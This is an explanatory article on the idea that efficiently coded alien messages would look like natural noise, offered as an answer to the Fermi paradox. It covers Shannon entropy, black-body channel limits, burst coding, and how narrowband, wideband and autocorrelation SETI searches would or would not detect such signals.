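# Alien signals indistinguishable from noise as a solution to the Fermi paradox

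## What is the argument, and why does compressed information look random?

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the expectation that other civilisations exist and the lack of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The Milky Way contains a few hundred billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, so if technological life arises around even a tiny fraction of them, some of it has had a very long time to become noticeable. People have proposed dozens of answers, and the physicist Stephen Webb has filled a book with them. In many of these answers, other civilisations don't exist or don't last.

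A different sort of answer comes from information theory. A message coded with maximum efficiency looks random to anyone who does not know the code. The Galaxy could therefore be full of alien messages that constantly reach our radio telescopes, and astronomers would mistake them for natural noise.

### Missing signals and missing visitors

Astronomers have detected no artificial signals from space. They have also found no alien visitors, probes or large engineering works. These are two separate kinds of missing evidence, and they are easy to confuse.

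The absence of alien visitors is hard to explain because the Galaxy is so old compared with the time it takes to cross. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of the traces that alien technology might leave, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate that a craft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in a million years. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so there has been time for 4,500 crossings since it formed. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 used similar reasoning to conclude that we are alone. Vidal and colleagues reject that conclusion because hardly anyone has looked systematically for probes or for traces of a visit. In *The Great Filter* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson defines the "Great Silence" as the fact that extraterrestrials have not substantially colonised the Earth, a definition that does not involve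 radio.

An argument about how messages are coded seems to address only the missing signals, because compressing messages would not hide a spacecraft orbiting the Earth.

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has mostly consisted of listening for signals. Robert Freitas's 1980 paper *Interstellar Probes* estimated that searchers had spent about 100,000 hours on deliberate signals, about 1,000 on eavesdropping, and essentially none on probes and artefacts. According to Vidal and colleagues, radio is still the most searched part of the spectrum, and narrowband signals are the most searched type. A narrowband signal packs its power into about a hertz of radio spectrum, narrower than any known natural source, so its width alone suggests it may be artificial. A wideband signal spreads its power over kilohertz to gigahertz, so its width doesn't distinguish it from natural sources.

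The kind of signal a telescope might pick up also depends on whom the sender meant it for. A beacon is meant for receivers who do not know it is there, and Vidal and colleagues expect a good one to be strong, long-lasting and "anti-cryptographic", meaning as easy to decode as the sender can make it. Leakage is radiation that escapes from a civilisation's own activities. Ours includes military radar and transmissions from the Deep Space Network, the antennas NASA uses to command its distant spacecraft. A telescope might also intercept a message between two other civilisations if the Earth happened to lie in the beam.

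### The argument in four steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Advanced senders code their messages efficiently.
2. An efficiently coded message looks like noise to anyone without the code.
3. Our searches reject whatever looks like noise.
4. Therefore silence is what we should expect, even in an inhabited Galaxy.

The case for efficient senders is partly physics and partly a guess about habits. The intensity of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so every bit sent between stars is expensive, and Vidal and colleagues suggest that of any two ways of communicating, the one with more bits per watt is the likelier candidate. The guess about habits is that practice makes perfect. Mark Newman, a physicist at the University of Michigan, reckoned in his university's press release *Hello, Hello, Earth?* (2004) that a few hundred years would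 be enough to find the most efficient coding. Earth's own radio and television, according to the release, would give us away at once. (Much of that broadcasting has since moved to digital, compressed formats, which counts a little in the guess's favour.)

Astronomers can check whether searches reject noise by examining their instruments and software. The claim that efficient code looks like noise is mathematical, and without it the argument would be little more than speculation that aliens are strange. But "noise" has two meanings here. In the mathematics, it means an unpredictable string of symbols, while the noise that astronomers discard is a hiss of radio waves with a particular strength and spectrum. The conclusion follows only if a signal that carries the unpredictable string also resembles the hiss.

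### Entropy and a worked code

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, founded information theory in 1948 with a measure of how much information a source of messages produces. Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, write it as

S = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of one possible message and the sum runs over all of them. S is the entropy. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits; physicists tend to use natural logarithms, which only changes S by a constant factor.

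The quantity −log p measures how surprising a message is. A message that was certain (p = 1) has zero surprise, one with a probability of 1/8 has three bits, and the entropy S is the average over all possible messages. Entropy is largest when all messages are equally likely, because then no guess is better than another. In the Michigan press release's example, an e-mail that begins AAAAA probably continues with another A, which adds very little information, whereas the letter after RPLUOFQX can't be guessed. But RPLUOFQX could equally be a random jumble with no message in it.

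Suppose a sender uses four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and each symbol is independent of the one before. A simple code gives each symbol two bits (00, 01, 10 and 11). A better code gives the more common symbols shorter codewords.

| Symbol | Probability | Codeword | Probability × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 0.375 |
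| D | 1/8 | 111 | 0.375 |

The last column adds up to 1.75 bits a symbol, against 2 for the lazy code. Each codeword's length equals −log p, so the entropy is also 1.75 bits, and no code can have a shorter average length. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream into symbols without spaces between them.

The message ABAACABD, for example, has the four symbols in exactly their expected proportions. The lazy code turns it into 0001000010000111, in which five of the sixteen bits are ones. The better code turns it into 01000110010111, in which seven of the fourteen bits are ones.

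That even balance holds whatever bits came before. The first bit of a codeword is 0 if the symbol is A, which happens half the time. If the first bit is 1, the symbol must be B, C or D, and B has half of the remaining probability, so the second bit is also 0 half the time. After 11, C and D are equally likely, so the third bit is evenly split too. The output is therefore statistically the same as a string of fair coin flips.

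Even the codebook would help an eavesdropper less than one might think. Feed real coin flips into the decoder and out come A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each, just as from a genuine message. The only clue left is whether the letters make sense. (And if sense shows up as statistical habit, as when u follows q in English, then an ideal code would have exploited that too.)

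The same reasoning explains why a perfectly compressed message can have no pattern left in it. A pattern is anything that lets an observer predict the next bit better than a coin toss would. Suppose that after a certain run of bits, the next one is a 1 nine times in ten. That bit carries only about 0.47 bits of information but takes a whole bit to transmit, so a code that grouped many such bits together and gave shorter codewords to likelier outcomes could save about half. Similarly, ones make up on average 5/16 of the bits in the lazy code's output. An observer who knew nothing about the four symbols and noticed only the surplus of zeros could shorten the stream by about 10 per cent, when the most that any code could save is 12.5 per cent. Lachmann and colleagues therefore treat any regularity that would reveal a message as proof that its sender coded it less than optimally.

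Most real messages have been nothing like this. The Arecibo message, which astronomers beamed at a star cluster in 1974, is a simple picture in bits. Vidal and colleagues describe how Hector Zenil and co-workers recovered its two-dimensional layout with no prior knowledge of it. They looked for dips in the data's algorithmic complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data), and a fully compressed picture would have had no such dips.

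This reasoning applies to an ideal code on a noiseless channel. On a real link, some bits arrive wrong, so the sender has to add back some redundancy to let the receiver correct them. Shannon proved that suitable codes can make errors arbitrarily rare at any transmission rate below a limit called the channel capacity. Error correction is especially important between stars, where a request to resend a garbled passage takes years to arrive, and Vidal and colleagues point to protocols that include the correction information from the start. Good codes spread this redundancy over long blocks, where an outsider would struggle to find it. It is still a regularity, so in practice the signal is very hard to distinguish from noise rather than indistinguishable from it.

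### Compression is not encryption

Encryption also produces random-looking bits, by another route. Take the sixteen-bit lazy version of ABAACABD and a secret key of sixteen coin flips, and reverse each bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. The result is as random as the key. It is also still sixteen bits long, where compression would have brought it down to fourteen. Nor can anyone without the key compress it afterwards, because for them the pattern has gone. (Engineers who want both therefore compress first and encrypt second.)

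The difference between compression and encryption matters because senders use them for different reasons. Compression saves time or energy, and the resemblance to noise is a by-product, while encryption is meant to keep others out. The compression version of the argument therefore assumes only that aliens want to be efficient, whereas the encryption version, which the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden made popular, assumes that they are secretive. Ordinary encryption also conceals only what a message says. Hiding the message's existence requires steganography, the hiding of data inside other, innocent-looking data, which takes further effort and a further motive.

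### From Shannon to the SETI literature

Some early SETI writers hoped that statistics could identify an artificial source. Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), the English translation of a 1969 Soviet collection, includes a proposal by V. Siforov to chart the amplitude and phase of an incoming narrowband signal and judge from their distribution whether the signal was natural or artificial. The method depends on artificial signals having distinctive statistics, which an ideally efficient signal would lack.

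The connection with Shannon was in the SETI literature by 1979. Freitas (1979) wrote in *Xenology* that, according to Shannon's theory, the most efficient signals would be indistinguishable from random thermal noise. He inferred that the builders of beacons would probably not aim for maximum efficiency, since a signal that looks like noise attracts little attention, and that if they did, they would add a conspicuous "call signal". He did not offer the resemblance to noise as an explanation of the silence.

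The link to the Fermi paradox came up in October 1996 on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to remake human life through technology. Steve Witham had adapted Arthur C. Clarke's line about advanced technology and magic into the slogan "Sufficiently advanced communication is indistinguishable from noise." He explained that cryptographers try to reveal as little as possible, and that for anyone compressing data, any part of a signal that doesn't resemble noise wastes bandwidth. In a reply on the list, Hind (1996) concluded that we may only ever see civilisations less advanced than our own.

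Witham had gone a good deal further, suggesting that life evolves into information so well packed that it looks like sunlight and dirt: "I would expect a colonized universe to look exactly like a barren one." If he was right, this would explain the missing visitors as well as the missing signals. Hanson (1996) quoted the passage in *Great Filter, Low Profile, Cryptocosmology* to dispute it. He replied that noise-like traffic is to be expected only on long channels, where transmission takes a lot of resources compared with the computing at either end. There is no strong reason to expect it on short channels. Physicists can also see which natural systems exchange information with which, and how fast, and to Hanson this pattern looked nothing like a computer's circuit diagram. His argument seems right, and it makes the premise about efficient senders reasonable for a radio link between stars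 but not for a handful of soil.

In reply Witham (1996), in *Cryptocosmology*, largely gave up on efficiency. The motive was now that advanced civilisations have to hide, and if hiding is an absolute constraint, efficiency comes second. He also granted that the aim would be to look natural, which is not the same as looking like noise, since nature is full of orderly patterns. That costs the idea most of its appeal. A thrifty civilisation can vanish into the static without being afraid of anyone. Witham's civilisations need a reason for fear, and all of them need it. (Porter (1996) was reminded of Stanisław Lem's *A Perfect Vacuum*, in which a fictional cosmologist explains the laws of physics as the work of early civilisations that wanted to keep out of one another's way. Coding plays no part in the idea as Porter describes it.)

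The most important objection for radio came from a subscriber posting as CurtAdams, whom Leitl (1996) quoted and answered. Adams agreed that the message itself will sound like line noise. But he argued that its spectrum will not look like black-body radiation, the radiation of an ideal hot object, unless someone makes an extreme effort that does nothing for communication. In that case, he said, we are back to asking why everybody is trying to hide. Leitl answered that noise has a flat spectrum and that a fast signal with little redundancy will be fairly flat too.

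Leitl has a point about the inside of a channel, where random bits can spread their power fairly evenly. But Adams was asking about the channel as a whole, and compressing the bits does not determine how wide it is or where it stops. It would be peculiar for a star to emit a block of noise one megahertz wide with sharp edges. The day before, Sandberg (1996) had suggested that a civilisation with a great deal to send would use the shortest wavelengths it could, so we might look for bursts of gamma-ray noise, which would be hard to overlook even though nobody could read them.

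In a 1999 preprint, which the *American Journal of Physics* published in 2004, Lachmann, Newman and Moore proved that the most informative electromagnetic transmission for a given energy does have a black-body spectrum. Their subtitle, "Why any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from noise", is another variation on Clarke. Newman told his university's press office that people who search for alien signals were "probably wasting their time".

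Vidal and colleagues are more measured in their 2026 review. Citing a 2002 book by Stephen Wolfram, they call the noise-like appearance of highly compressed signals "deeply problematic for SETI". They are discussing the case where we eavesdrop on a private link between two other civilisations. They think decoding such a link would most likely be nearly impossible, but that we might still be able to tell it was in use.

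## Can a radio message be identical to heat radiation?

A transmitter could send each 1 of a compressed message as a clean pulse and each 0 as a pause, and the signal would look nothing like natural noise. So the argument also requires that the most efficient signal look like noise. Shannon proved this for a noisy channel of limited bandwidth. The black-body theorem of Lachmann, Newman and Moore covers radiation of every frequency in a noiseless channel.

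### The best waveform for a noisy band

Suppose a signal occupies a band B hertz wide and arrives with average power S, on top of random noise with power N. Shannon's channel capacity, in bits per second, is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

A one-megahertz band in which the signal is as strong as the noise can carry a million bits per second. Carrying two million takes three times as much signal power, and carrying four million takes fifteen times as much.

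Voltages taken at regular intervals, 2B per second, completely describe a signal in a band of B hertz. The receiver measures each voltage with a random error. The information it gains is its uncertainty about the measured value before the measurement, minus the part of that uncertainty due to the error. The sender can't control the error, so the best signal is noise that makes the measured values as unpredictable as the power allows.

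At a fixed average power, the most unpredictable distribution is the Gaussian, or bell curve. If the noise is Gaussian, the sum of signal and noise can only be Gaussian if the signal is too. Successive values must also be independent, or the receiver could partly predict them, and this independence makes the spectrum flat across the band. A voltage with these properties is white Gaussian noise, which a warm resistor also produces.

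This result is strong but needs two qualifications. When a signal is much weaker than the noise, switching between two voltages achieves nearly the full capacity, so a sender of faint signals gains little by making its voltages follow a bell curve. The spectrum should also be flat only if the background is flat. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) explains that where the background varies with frequency, the best signal fills in the quietest frequencies until signal and noise add up to a constant. An efficient sender would therefore complement the natural spectrum rather than copy it.

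### A tube full of photons

Lachmann and colleagues asked what happens if the sender can use any frequency and is limited only by energy. They began by imagining a long tube with perfectly reflecting walls. The sender can put the radiation in the tube into any state, and then hands the whole tube to the receiver. Each possible message corresponds to one state, which specifies how many photons occupy each mode, or wave pattern that fits in the tube.

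How much information can such tubes carry if their average energy is fixed? The quantity to maximise is Shannon's entropy, which has the same formula as the entropy of thermodynamics. Physicists solved that problem long ago. The probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy, and the average number of photons in a mode follows the Bose–Einstein distribution:

n = 1 / (e^(ε/T) − 1)

Here ε is the energy of one photon in that mode and T is a temperature, in units of energy. Nothing in the tube has to be hot, because T is the parameter that keeps the average energy within the allowed limit.

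Next the sender removes one end of the tube and lets the photons fly out towards a receiver. Counting the modes that point in the right direction gives a spectrum proportional to ε³/(e^(ε/T) − 1), exactly that of a black body. No other transmission could carry more information, because one could run it backwards in time, trap it in a tube of the same size, and have a set of states with more entropy than the maximum.

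The power P sets the temperature:

T⁴ = 15h³c²d²P / (2π⁴AₜAᵣ)

where Aₜ and Aᵣ are the areas of transmitter and receiver, d is the distance between them, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. The information rate grows as P to the power 3/4, so doubling the power brings about 68 per cent more bits. For one watt between apertures of one square metre, a metre apart, the limit is 1.61 × 10²¹ bits per second. The formula puts the temperature of that transmission at about 86 kelvin, colder than anywhere on Earth.

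Lachmann and colleagues describe this as only a thought experiment. They set an upper limit but do not show how to reach it, and nobody knows how to build a transmitter that prepares arbitrary states of radiation at every frequency.

### Between stars, direction carries almost nothing

The figure of 10²¹ bits depends on a receiver that records where each photon lands or its direction of travel, as a camera does. Most receivers register only a photon's energy, arrival time and perhaps polarisation. This leaves far fewer modes to fill, and the best spectrum becomes proportional to ε/(e^(ε/T) − 1). This is the one-dimensional black-body spectrum, which a hot object would have if space had only one dimension. One watt then carries at most 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, about 8,000 times less.

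This second limit is much older than the tube. Lachmann and colleagues credit it to Lebedev and Levitin, who derived it in 1963 from the thermodynamics of the receiver, and they refer readers to a 1994 review by Caves and Drummond for its history. (Oddly, the speed of light drops out of the formula, so sound would do just as well.)

The two spectra differ most at low frequencies, where the ordinary one rises as the square of the frequency and the one-dimensional one is flat. In the abstract of their 1999 preprint, Lachmann and colleagues called the one-dimensional spectrum "easily distinguished" from the ordinary kind, a phrase the 2004 abstract omits. The difference matters a good deal for the Fermi paradox because a short calculation shows that the one-dimensional case applies between stars.

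Direction can carry information only if the receiver can tell one part of the transmitter from another. A dish of width Dᵣ resolves angles down to about λ/Dᵣ, where λ is the wavelength, and a transmitter of width Dₜ at distance d spans an angle of Dₜ/d. The product of the two widths therefore has to exceed λd, or in terms of areas, √(AₜAᵣ) has to exceed λd. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, or 4 × 10¹⁶ metres. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, λd is 4 × 10¹⁵ square metres, which requires a circular dish about 70,000 kilometres across at each end, more than five times the diameter of the Earth. Visible and infrared light need smaller dishes, but even at one micrometre they have to be about 225 kilometres wide.

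The one-dimensional formula gives the ideal one-watt message a temperature of about a million kelvin. Half its power lies at wavelengths shorter than about 13 nanometres, in the extreme ultraviolet and X-rays, and less than a millionth falls below 10 gigahertz. To send only radio, the sender has to cut off the higher frequencies, which leaves a flat block of noise with edges, the shape CurtAdams had objected to on the Extropians list.

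A dish antenna could help the disguise, because a dish of fixed size focuses high frequencies more tightly than low ones. If it radiates a one-dimensional spectrum, a distant observer in the middle of the beam receives each frequency boosted in proportion to its square, which turns the spectrum back into an ordinary black-body one. The dish would look like a small hot disc. But once most of the signal misses the receiver, the one-dimensional spectrum is no longer the best one for getting information to it.

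### When most of the signal misses

A receiver catches roughly AₜAᵣ/(λ²d²) of the transmitted power, a formula that *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026) uses to argue for short wavelengths. This fraction grows with the square of the frequency, which changes the optimal spectrum. Giovannetti, Guha and colleagues (2004), in *Classical capacity of the lossy bosonic channel*, derived the exact capacity of a link that loses photons. The best spectrum is still that of a one-dimensional black body if every frequency suffers the same loss, but it favours high frequencies if the loss follows the free-space formula.

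Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, says that the optimal spectrum for a transmitter too distant to resolve climbs steadily to the highest frequency the equipment can handle and contains nothing below about a tenth of that, so it is not a black body. In the same passage, he reports an expectation that practical limits will lead back to some kind of black body, hotter and exponentially suppressed, which is hard to reconcile with the rest. His undated talk *Interstellar communication* cites a 2024 paper with Lacki, then still in preparation, on the question of the best spectrum. So the theorem behind the argument's most striking form doesn't cover the distant transmitters the argument is about, and the correct replacement seems to be unsettled.

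Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar Communication. III. Optimal Frequency to Maximize Data Rate*, had already challenged the black-body claim with astronomical evidence. Natural sources are almost never perfect black bodies, because the elements in a star's atmosphere absorb particular wavelengths. They cite a survey in which only 17 of 789,593 spectra matched a black body to within about one per cent, and the astronomers who found those 17 suspected they were young white dwarfs. A perfect black body would therefore attract attention. This argument is convincing for visible light but weaker for radio, because a radio telescope records only a small slice of the spectrum, over which perfect and imperfect black bodies look much the same.

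Interstellar gas also makes it harder to disguise a message as heat radiation. The gas is nearly opaque at wavelengths between about 50 and 91 nanometres, even over the distance to the nearest stars. A sender who wanted to save energy would transmit no photons at those wavelengths, so Hippke and Forgan expect the signal's spectrum to have sharp rectangular gaps where a natural source's spectrum would fade smoothly.

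Hippke and Forgan also doubt that spreading a message over the whole spectrum is worth the effort. A laser with a narrow range of colours can already place each photon in any of some 10¹⁰ slots per second by combining timing with small shifts in frequency, and adding more slots increases capacity only logarithmically. They find the capacity of a black-body spectrum "virtually identical" to the laser's until the receiver collects more than about 10¹⁰ photons per second. That is comparable to the light a square metre receives from the nearest stars, so a sender that bright would be prominent in the sky.

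"Virtually identical" is too strong. If one photon arrives per second, the choice among 10¹⁰ slots conveys about 33 bits and the choice among 10¹⁵ conveys about 50. Hippke (2018), in *Interstellar Communication. VIII. Hard limits on the number of bits per photon*, himself gives an ultimate limit of about 49 bits for light of one micrometre that uses the full bandwidth. Still, gaining about 50% more bits is not worth using a hundred thousand times the bandwidth if that needs a transmitter that nobody knows how to build. The signal must also compete with light from the sender's own star. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) points out that squeezing photons into short times or narrow frequencies greatly reduces the energy needed to outshine the star. A black-body signal does neither, so it would need much more energy.

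### Saving energy with bursts

A more basic problem at radio frequencies is that the photon theorem assumes a noiseless link. The cosmic microwave background, the 2.7-kelvin glow left over from the early universe, puts about eleven photons into every mode at 5 gigahertz. *Photon information efficiency limits in deep-space optical communications* (2025) notes that the ordinary Shannon limit applies under such a strong background. The question for radio is then how a sender with plenty of bandwidth can save energy under Shannon's formula.

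Messerschmitt, a communications engineer at Berkeley, observes in *Design for minimum energy in starship and interstellar communication* (2014) that engineers on Earth economise on bandwidth because regulators ration it, but energy is the expensive resource over interstellar distances. As the band widens, the received energy needed per bit falls towards a minimum of 0.69 times the noise power per hertz. At 5 gigahertz, with only the microwave background as noise, that minimum is eight photons per bit. Delivering that energy over 1,000 light years between two 300-metre dishes takes 0.46 watt-hours per bit at the transmitter, or roughly $400 of electricity per megabyte. Messerschmitt expects real equipment to need ten to a hundred times more.

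The first increases in bandwidth save the most energy. A signal with one hertz of bandwidth for each bit per second needs 44 per cent more energy than the minimum, and one with ten hertz needs only 3 per cent more. Beyond that, extra bandwidth saves almost no energy, but it allows a much simpler code. In Messerschmitt's code, the sender divides a stretch of time and frequency into a grid and puts a single burst of energy into one cell, using the choice of cell to encode the message. His example has 8 time slots and 256 frequencies, which make 2,048 cells, so each burst conveys 11 bits. At one bit per second, a burst lasts 1.4 seconds and is 0.73 hertz wide, while the whole signal covers 186 hertz.

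He compares the result to a lighthouse, whose flashes are bright but rare. For an error rate of one bit in a thousand, his formula requires a burst with about 26 times the average noise energy of a cell. Spreading the same energy evenly over all 2,048 cells as continuous noise would raise the power in each by about 1.3 per cent. The signal would then be almost hidden, although its bandwidth and average power would be the same as before.

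At this bandwidth, an ideal continuous code that resembles noise would need less than a third of the energy of the bursts. The gap narrows only slowly as the grid grows, and a grid large enough for each burst to carry 22 bits already needs 190,000 hertz to send one bit per second. However large the grid, the bursts need at least twice the minimum energy per bit, because the receiver doesn't know the phase of the incoming wave. Repeating each burst at intervals can remove this factor of two, but it makes the individual bursts weaker and harder to notice.

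If bandwidth is unlimited, both designs can approach the same minimum energy, so energy use alone is no reason to prefer either. Messerschmitt prefers bursts because a stranger could work out the scheme from the signal alone. Codes that come closer to the limit in less bandwidth took engineers on Earth decades to find, and he doubts that two civilisations could arrive at the same one without coordination. He allows much more complex schemes for a starship and its home planet, which can agree on everything beforehand. Senders therefore have a reason to use noise-like signals for private links but to avoid them in messages to strangers.

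Bursts also have a practical advantage. Gas between the stars delays low frequencies more than high ones, which smears out any wideband waveform that the receiver doesn't correct. A burst with a narrow enough bandwidth and a short enough duration passes through almost undistorted. Messerschmitt puts the typical limit on bandwidth at between a kilohertz and a megahertz, and the typical limit on duration at between half a second and ten seconds unless the sender and receiver both correct for their acceleration. Both can estimate these limits by observing pulsars, so they could arrive at similar designs without prior contact.

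Engineers who design laser links reach a similar answer. Lubin, Messerschmitt and Morrison (2018) show in *Interstellar Mission Communications Low Background Regime* that, for photon-counting detectors and negligible background, the number of bits per photon cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of peak power to average power. Ten bits per photon therefore requires a laser whose peak power is about a thousand times its average power. A quantum receiver could in principle do better with light that has thermal statistics, but they know of no technology that would achieve this.

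Messerschmitt's longer report, *End-to-end interstellar communication system design for power efficiency* (2013; published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2015), argues that existing radio searches could look for burst signals after straightforward changes to their pattern recognition. Many search programs require a candidate to persist at one frequency, so they would detect these bursts and then discard them as false alarms.

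## Would our telescopes miss such a signal?

The argument also requires that searches reject whatever looks like noise. A telescope can register a signal's power without anyone recognising the signal as artificial, and astronomers could recognise it as artificial without being able to read it. Compression stops outsiders from reading a message but doesn't change the power that reaches the telescope. Whether we would miss such a signal therefore depends mostly on whether anything other than its content would show that it came from a machine.

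### How a narrowband search works

Most SETI searches look for a narrowband signal, in effect a steady tone. The narrowest natural signals are much wider and come from masers, clouds of gas that amplify microwaves much as a laser amplifies light. Garrett (2026), in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)*, puts the width of even their finest structure at more than 500 hertz.

To find a tone, a computer splits the telescope's signal into millions of channels a few hertz wide and measures the power in each repeatedly for several minutes. On a chart of frequency against time, a tone appears as a thin line. The line usually slopes because the Earth's rotation and the transmitter's motion keep changing the relative speed of the telescope and transmitter, which shifts the frequency received. The software therefore adds up the power along many trial slopes and reports any line that stands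 out from the channels around it. The observers then point the telescope elsewhere. If the tone is still there, it is almost certainly human interference, so they discard it.

*A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) gives the settings of one such survey by Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search programme. Its channels were 2.79 hertz wide, and its software covered slopes of up to 4 hertz per second. A signal spread evenly over 6 megahertz would divide its power equally among more than two million of those channels, so no line would stand out, however strong the signal was. The recording would contain the signal's power, but the software doesn't test for it. Croft points out that a different program could search the same recordings for wideband signals.

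### What spreading the signal costs

For a telescope that measures only power, the radiometer equation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

S/N = (P / kTB) × √(Bt)

Here P is the received power of the signal, B its bandwidth, t the observing time, T the noise temperature of the telescope and sky, and k Boltzmann's constant. The noise power in the band is kTB. The telescope averages about Bt independent measurements of this power, which reduces its fluctuations by a factor of √(Bt).

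Suppose a signal is as strong as the noise in one hertz of spectrum, and the telescope observes for ten minutes. The sender can put all the power into one hertz or spread it over 6 megahertz, the width of an American television channel. In units of the noise power in one hertz:

| | 1 Hz wide | 6 MHz wide |
|---|---|---|
| Signal power | 1 | 1 |
| Noise power in the band | 1 | 6,000,000 |
| Independent measurements | 600 | 3,600,000,000 |
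| Remaining fluctuation in the noise | 0.041 | 100 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 24.5 | 0.01 |

Spreading the signal cuts the ratio by a factor of √(6 × 10⁶), or about 2,450. Because received power falls with the square of the distance, the detection range shrinks by the square root of that factor, or about 50. If the telescope could detect the tone from 1,000 light years away, it could detect the wideband version from only 20. To make up the loss by observing for longer, the telescope would need 114 years instead of the ten minutes.

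The bandwidth makes no difference to the intended receiver, who knows the waveform and can add up the signal's voltage in step with it. So a sender who uses a wide band for efficiency unintentionally makes the signal much harder for strangers to detect. This seems a better explanation of missed signals than their resemblance to noise, since it applies even to wideband signals full of obvious patterns.

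A signal that looks like noise still adds power from one point on the sky. If the signal is strong enough, a telescope that makes images will show it as a dot, whatever its waveform.

### The transmitter and the message

In 2015, Edward Snowden suggested on the podcast *StarTalk* that well-encrypted alien traffic would look to us like the cosmic microwave background. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute in California, replied that SETI looks for the transmitter rather than the message.

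Snowden's comparison is a poor one. The microwave background comes from every direction with almost the same strength, while a transmitter is a single bright point. Encryption scrambles the bits and leaves the transmitter where it was. (The spectrum would probably differ too, since the ideal signal for a distant receiver is not an ordinary black body.)

Shostak's reply is right about encryption, but it doesn't fully answer the argument from efficiency. An analogue television station puts much of its power into a carrier, a steady tone that the picture signal modulates. A narrowband search would find the carrier, and scrambling the picture would not remove it. But an efficient sender has reason to remove it, because a steady tone uses power and conveys no information. Without a carrier, astronomers have to find the transmitter by its total power, with the penalty worked out above, or by some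 other regularity in the waveform.

Real transmissions have plenty of regularities, because a receiver has to find the right frequency and the start of each symbol, the stretch of waveform that stands for one or more bits. Many transmitters therefore add a pilot, a weak steady tone for receivers to lock on to. If a 6-megahertz signal puts 1 per cent of its power into a pilot one hertz wide, the pilot has about 24 times the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole signal, and a telescope could detect it from five times as far away.

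Timing can also distinguish a signal from noise. Transmitters usually send symbols at a fixed rate, and simple systems choose them from a short list, so the same waveforms recur even when the bits are perfectly random. Wi-Fi also copies the end of each symbol to its beginning to protect against echoes. Compressing the message doesn't remove this repetition, because it is in the waveform.

### Listening for repetition

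Autocorrelation finds repeated waveforms in a signal without any knowledge of the code behind them. A computer multiplies the voltage at each moment by the voltage a fixed time earlier and averages the products. In noise, positive and negative products cancel. If a waveform repeats after that delay, the products add up and the average stands out. The computer does this for millions of delays. Gas between the stars smears a wideband waveform, but it smears both copies the same way, so they still match.

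In *The Application of Autocorrelation SETI Search Techniques in a ATA Survey*, Harp, Ackermann and colleagues (2015) applied the method with the Allen Telescope Array, a group of 42 small dishes in northern California. They write that a powerful transmitter sending a thousand to a billion bits per second would look like a natural source to most radio telescopes, because its fluctuations are too fast for standard detectors. Nobody had properly checked that the bright radio sources in astronomers' catalogues are all natural. Natural sources such as pulsars and quasars do not repeat their electric field in detail, so Harp and colleagues expect only engineered signals to show up in this test.

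Between January 2010 and March 2011 they made 243 observations, typically ten minutes long, in bands 7 megahertz wide. About half were of bright sources such as quasars, pulsars and supernova remnants, and most of the others were of stars with planets. As a check, they pointed the array at the Deep Impact spacecraft, which was then beyond the Moon's orbit, and its transmission stood out clearly.

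The search found ten signals that had no counterpart in the ordinary power spectrum. All ten came from human technology, since they appeared when the array was pointing in different directions. One repeated every 10.000 milliseconds, and such a round number in human units also suggests a human source. The most telling was an unidentified signal in a band that regulators reserve for radio astronomy. It had gone unnoticed at the observatory for nearly a decade because it spread its power almost evenly from 1,400 to 1,470 megahertz and so made no visible feature in the spectrum. Astronomers can evidently overlook a strong artificial signal in their own data if it is wide and even enough, though they can find it in ten minutes with the right test.

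The survey's limits on alien signals are weak. Harp and colleagues detected no such signal in 89 observations of bright sources, and conclude with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of such sources carry a repeating signal of the kind they could detect. Their abstract gives 1 per cent, which doesn't match the calculation. Covering all the bright sources from 1 to 10 gigahertz would take about four million observations.

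Autocorrelation is also insensitive. They estimate that detecting a wideband signal by autocorrelation would take a transmitter about 10,000 times as powerful as the weakest one whose tone a narrowband search could detect, and that detecting it by measuring total power would take one about 2,000 times as powerful. They recommend that future searches run autocorrelation alongside a narrowband search and an imaging survey of total power.

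A sender could also evade the autocorrelation test. The more symbols a code uses, the less often each one recurs, and Harp and colleagues call it difficult but not impossible to design a protocol that autocorrelation can't detect. The ideal signal for a noisy channel, which has a Gaussian waveform, would evade it. That signal would also escape the search that Painter and colleagues ran in 2025 on thousands of stars in Breakthrough Listen's archive. As Croft describes it, they looked for blocks of spectrum whose statistics depart from a Gaussian, and an ideal signal's statistics don't.

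### The leakage of a whole planet

When power is the only clue, astronomers can still examine where it comes from, how large the source is and how its spectrum is shaped. In May 2026, Garrett proposed a way to do this for planets whose combined radio leakage forms a faint, continuous glow across gigahertz of spectrum, with no single transmission standing out.

The Earth is becoming such a planet. Fifty years ago its leakage came mainly from a fairly small number of powerful television and radio stations, but now vast numbers of phones, base stations, Wi-Fi routers and radars contribute. In 2023, Saide, Garrett and Heeralall-Issur simulated how the world's mobile-phone towers would look from nearby stars. Garrett used that work and a later simulation of radars to estimate the Earth's total leakage at about 400 watts per hertz at frequencies of one to two gigahertz. He then assumed that leakage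 grows in proportion to energy use, which gives 400,000 watts per hertz for a civilisation that commands the energy resources of a planet. That scaling is a guess, since a civilisation that used more cables and tighter beams would leak less.

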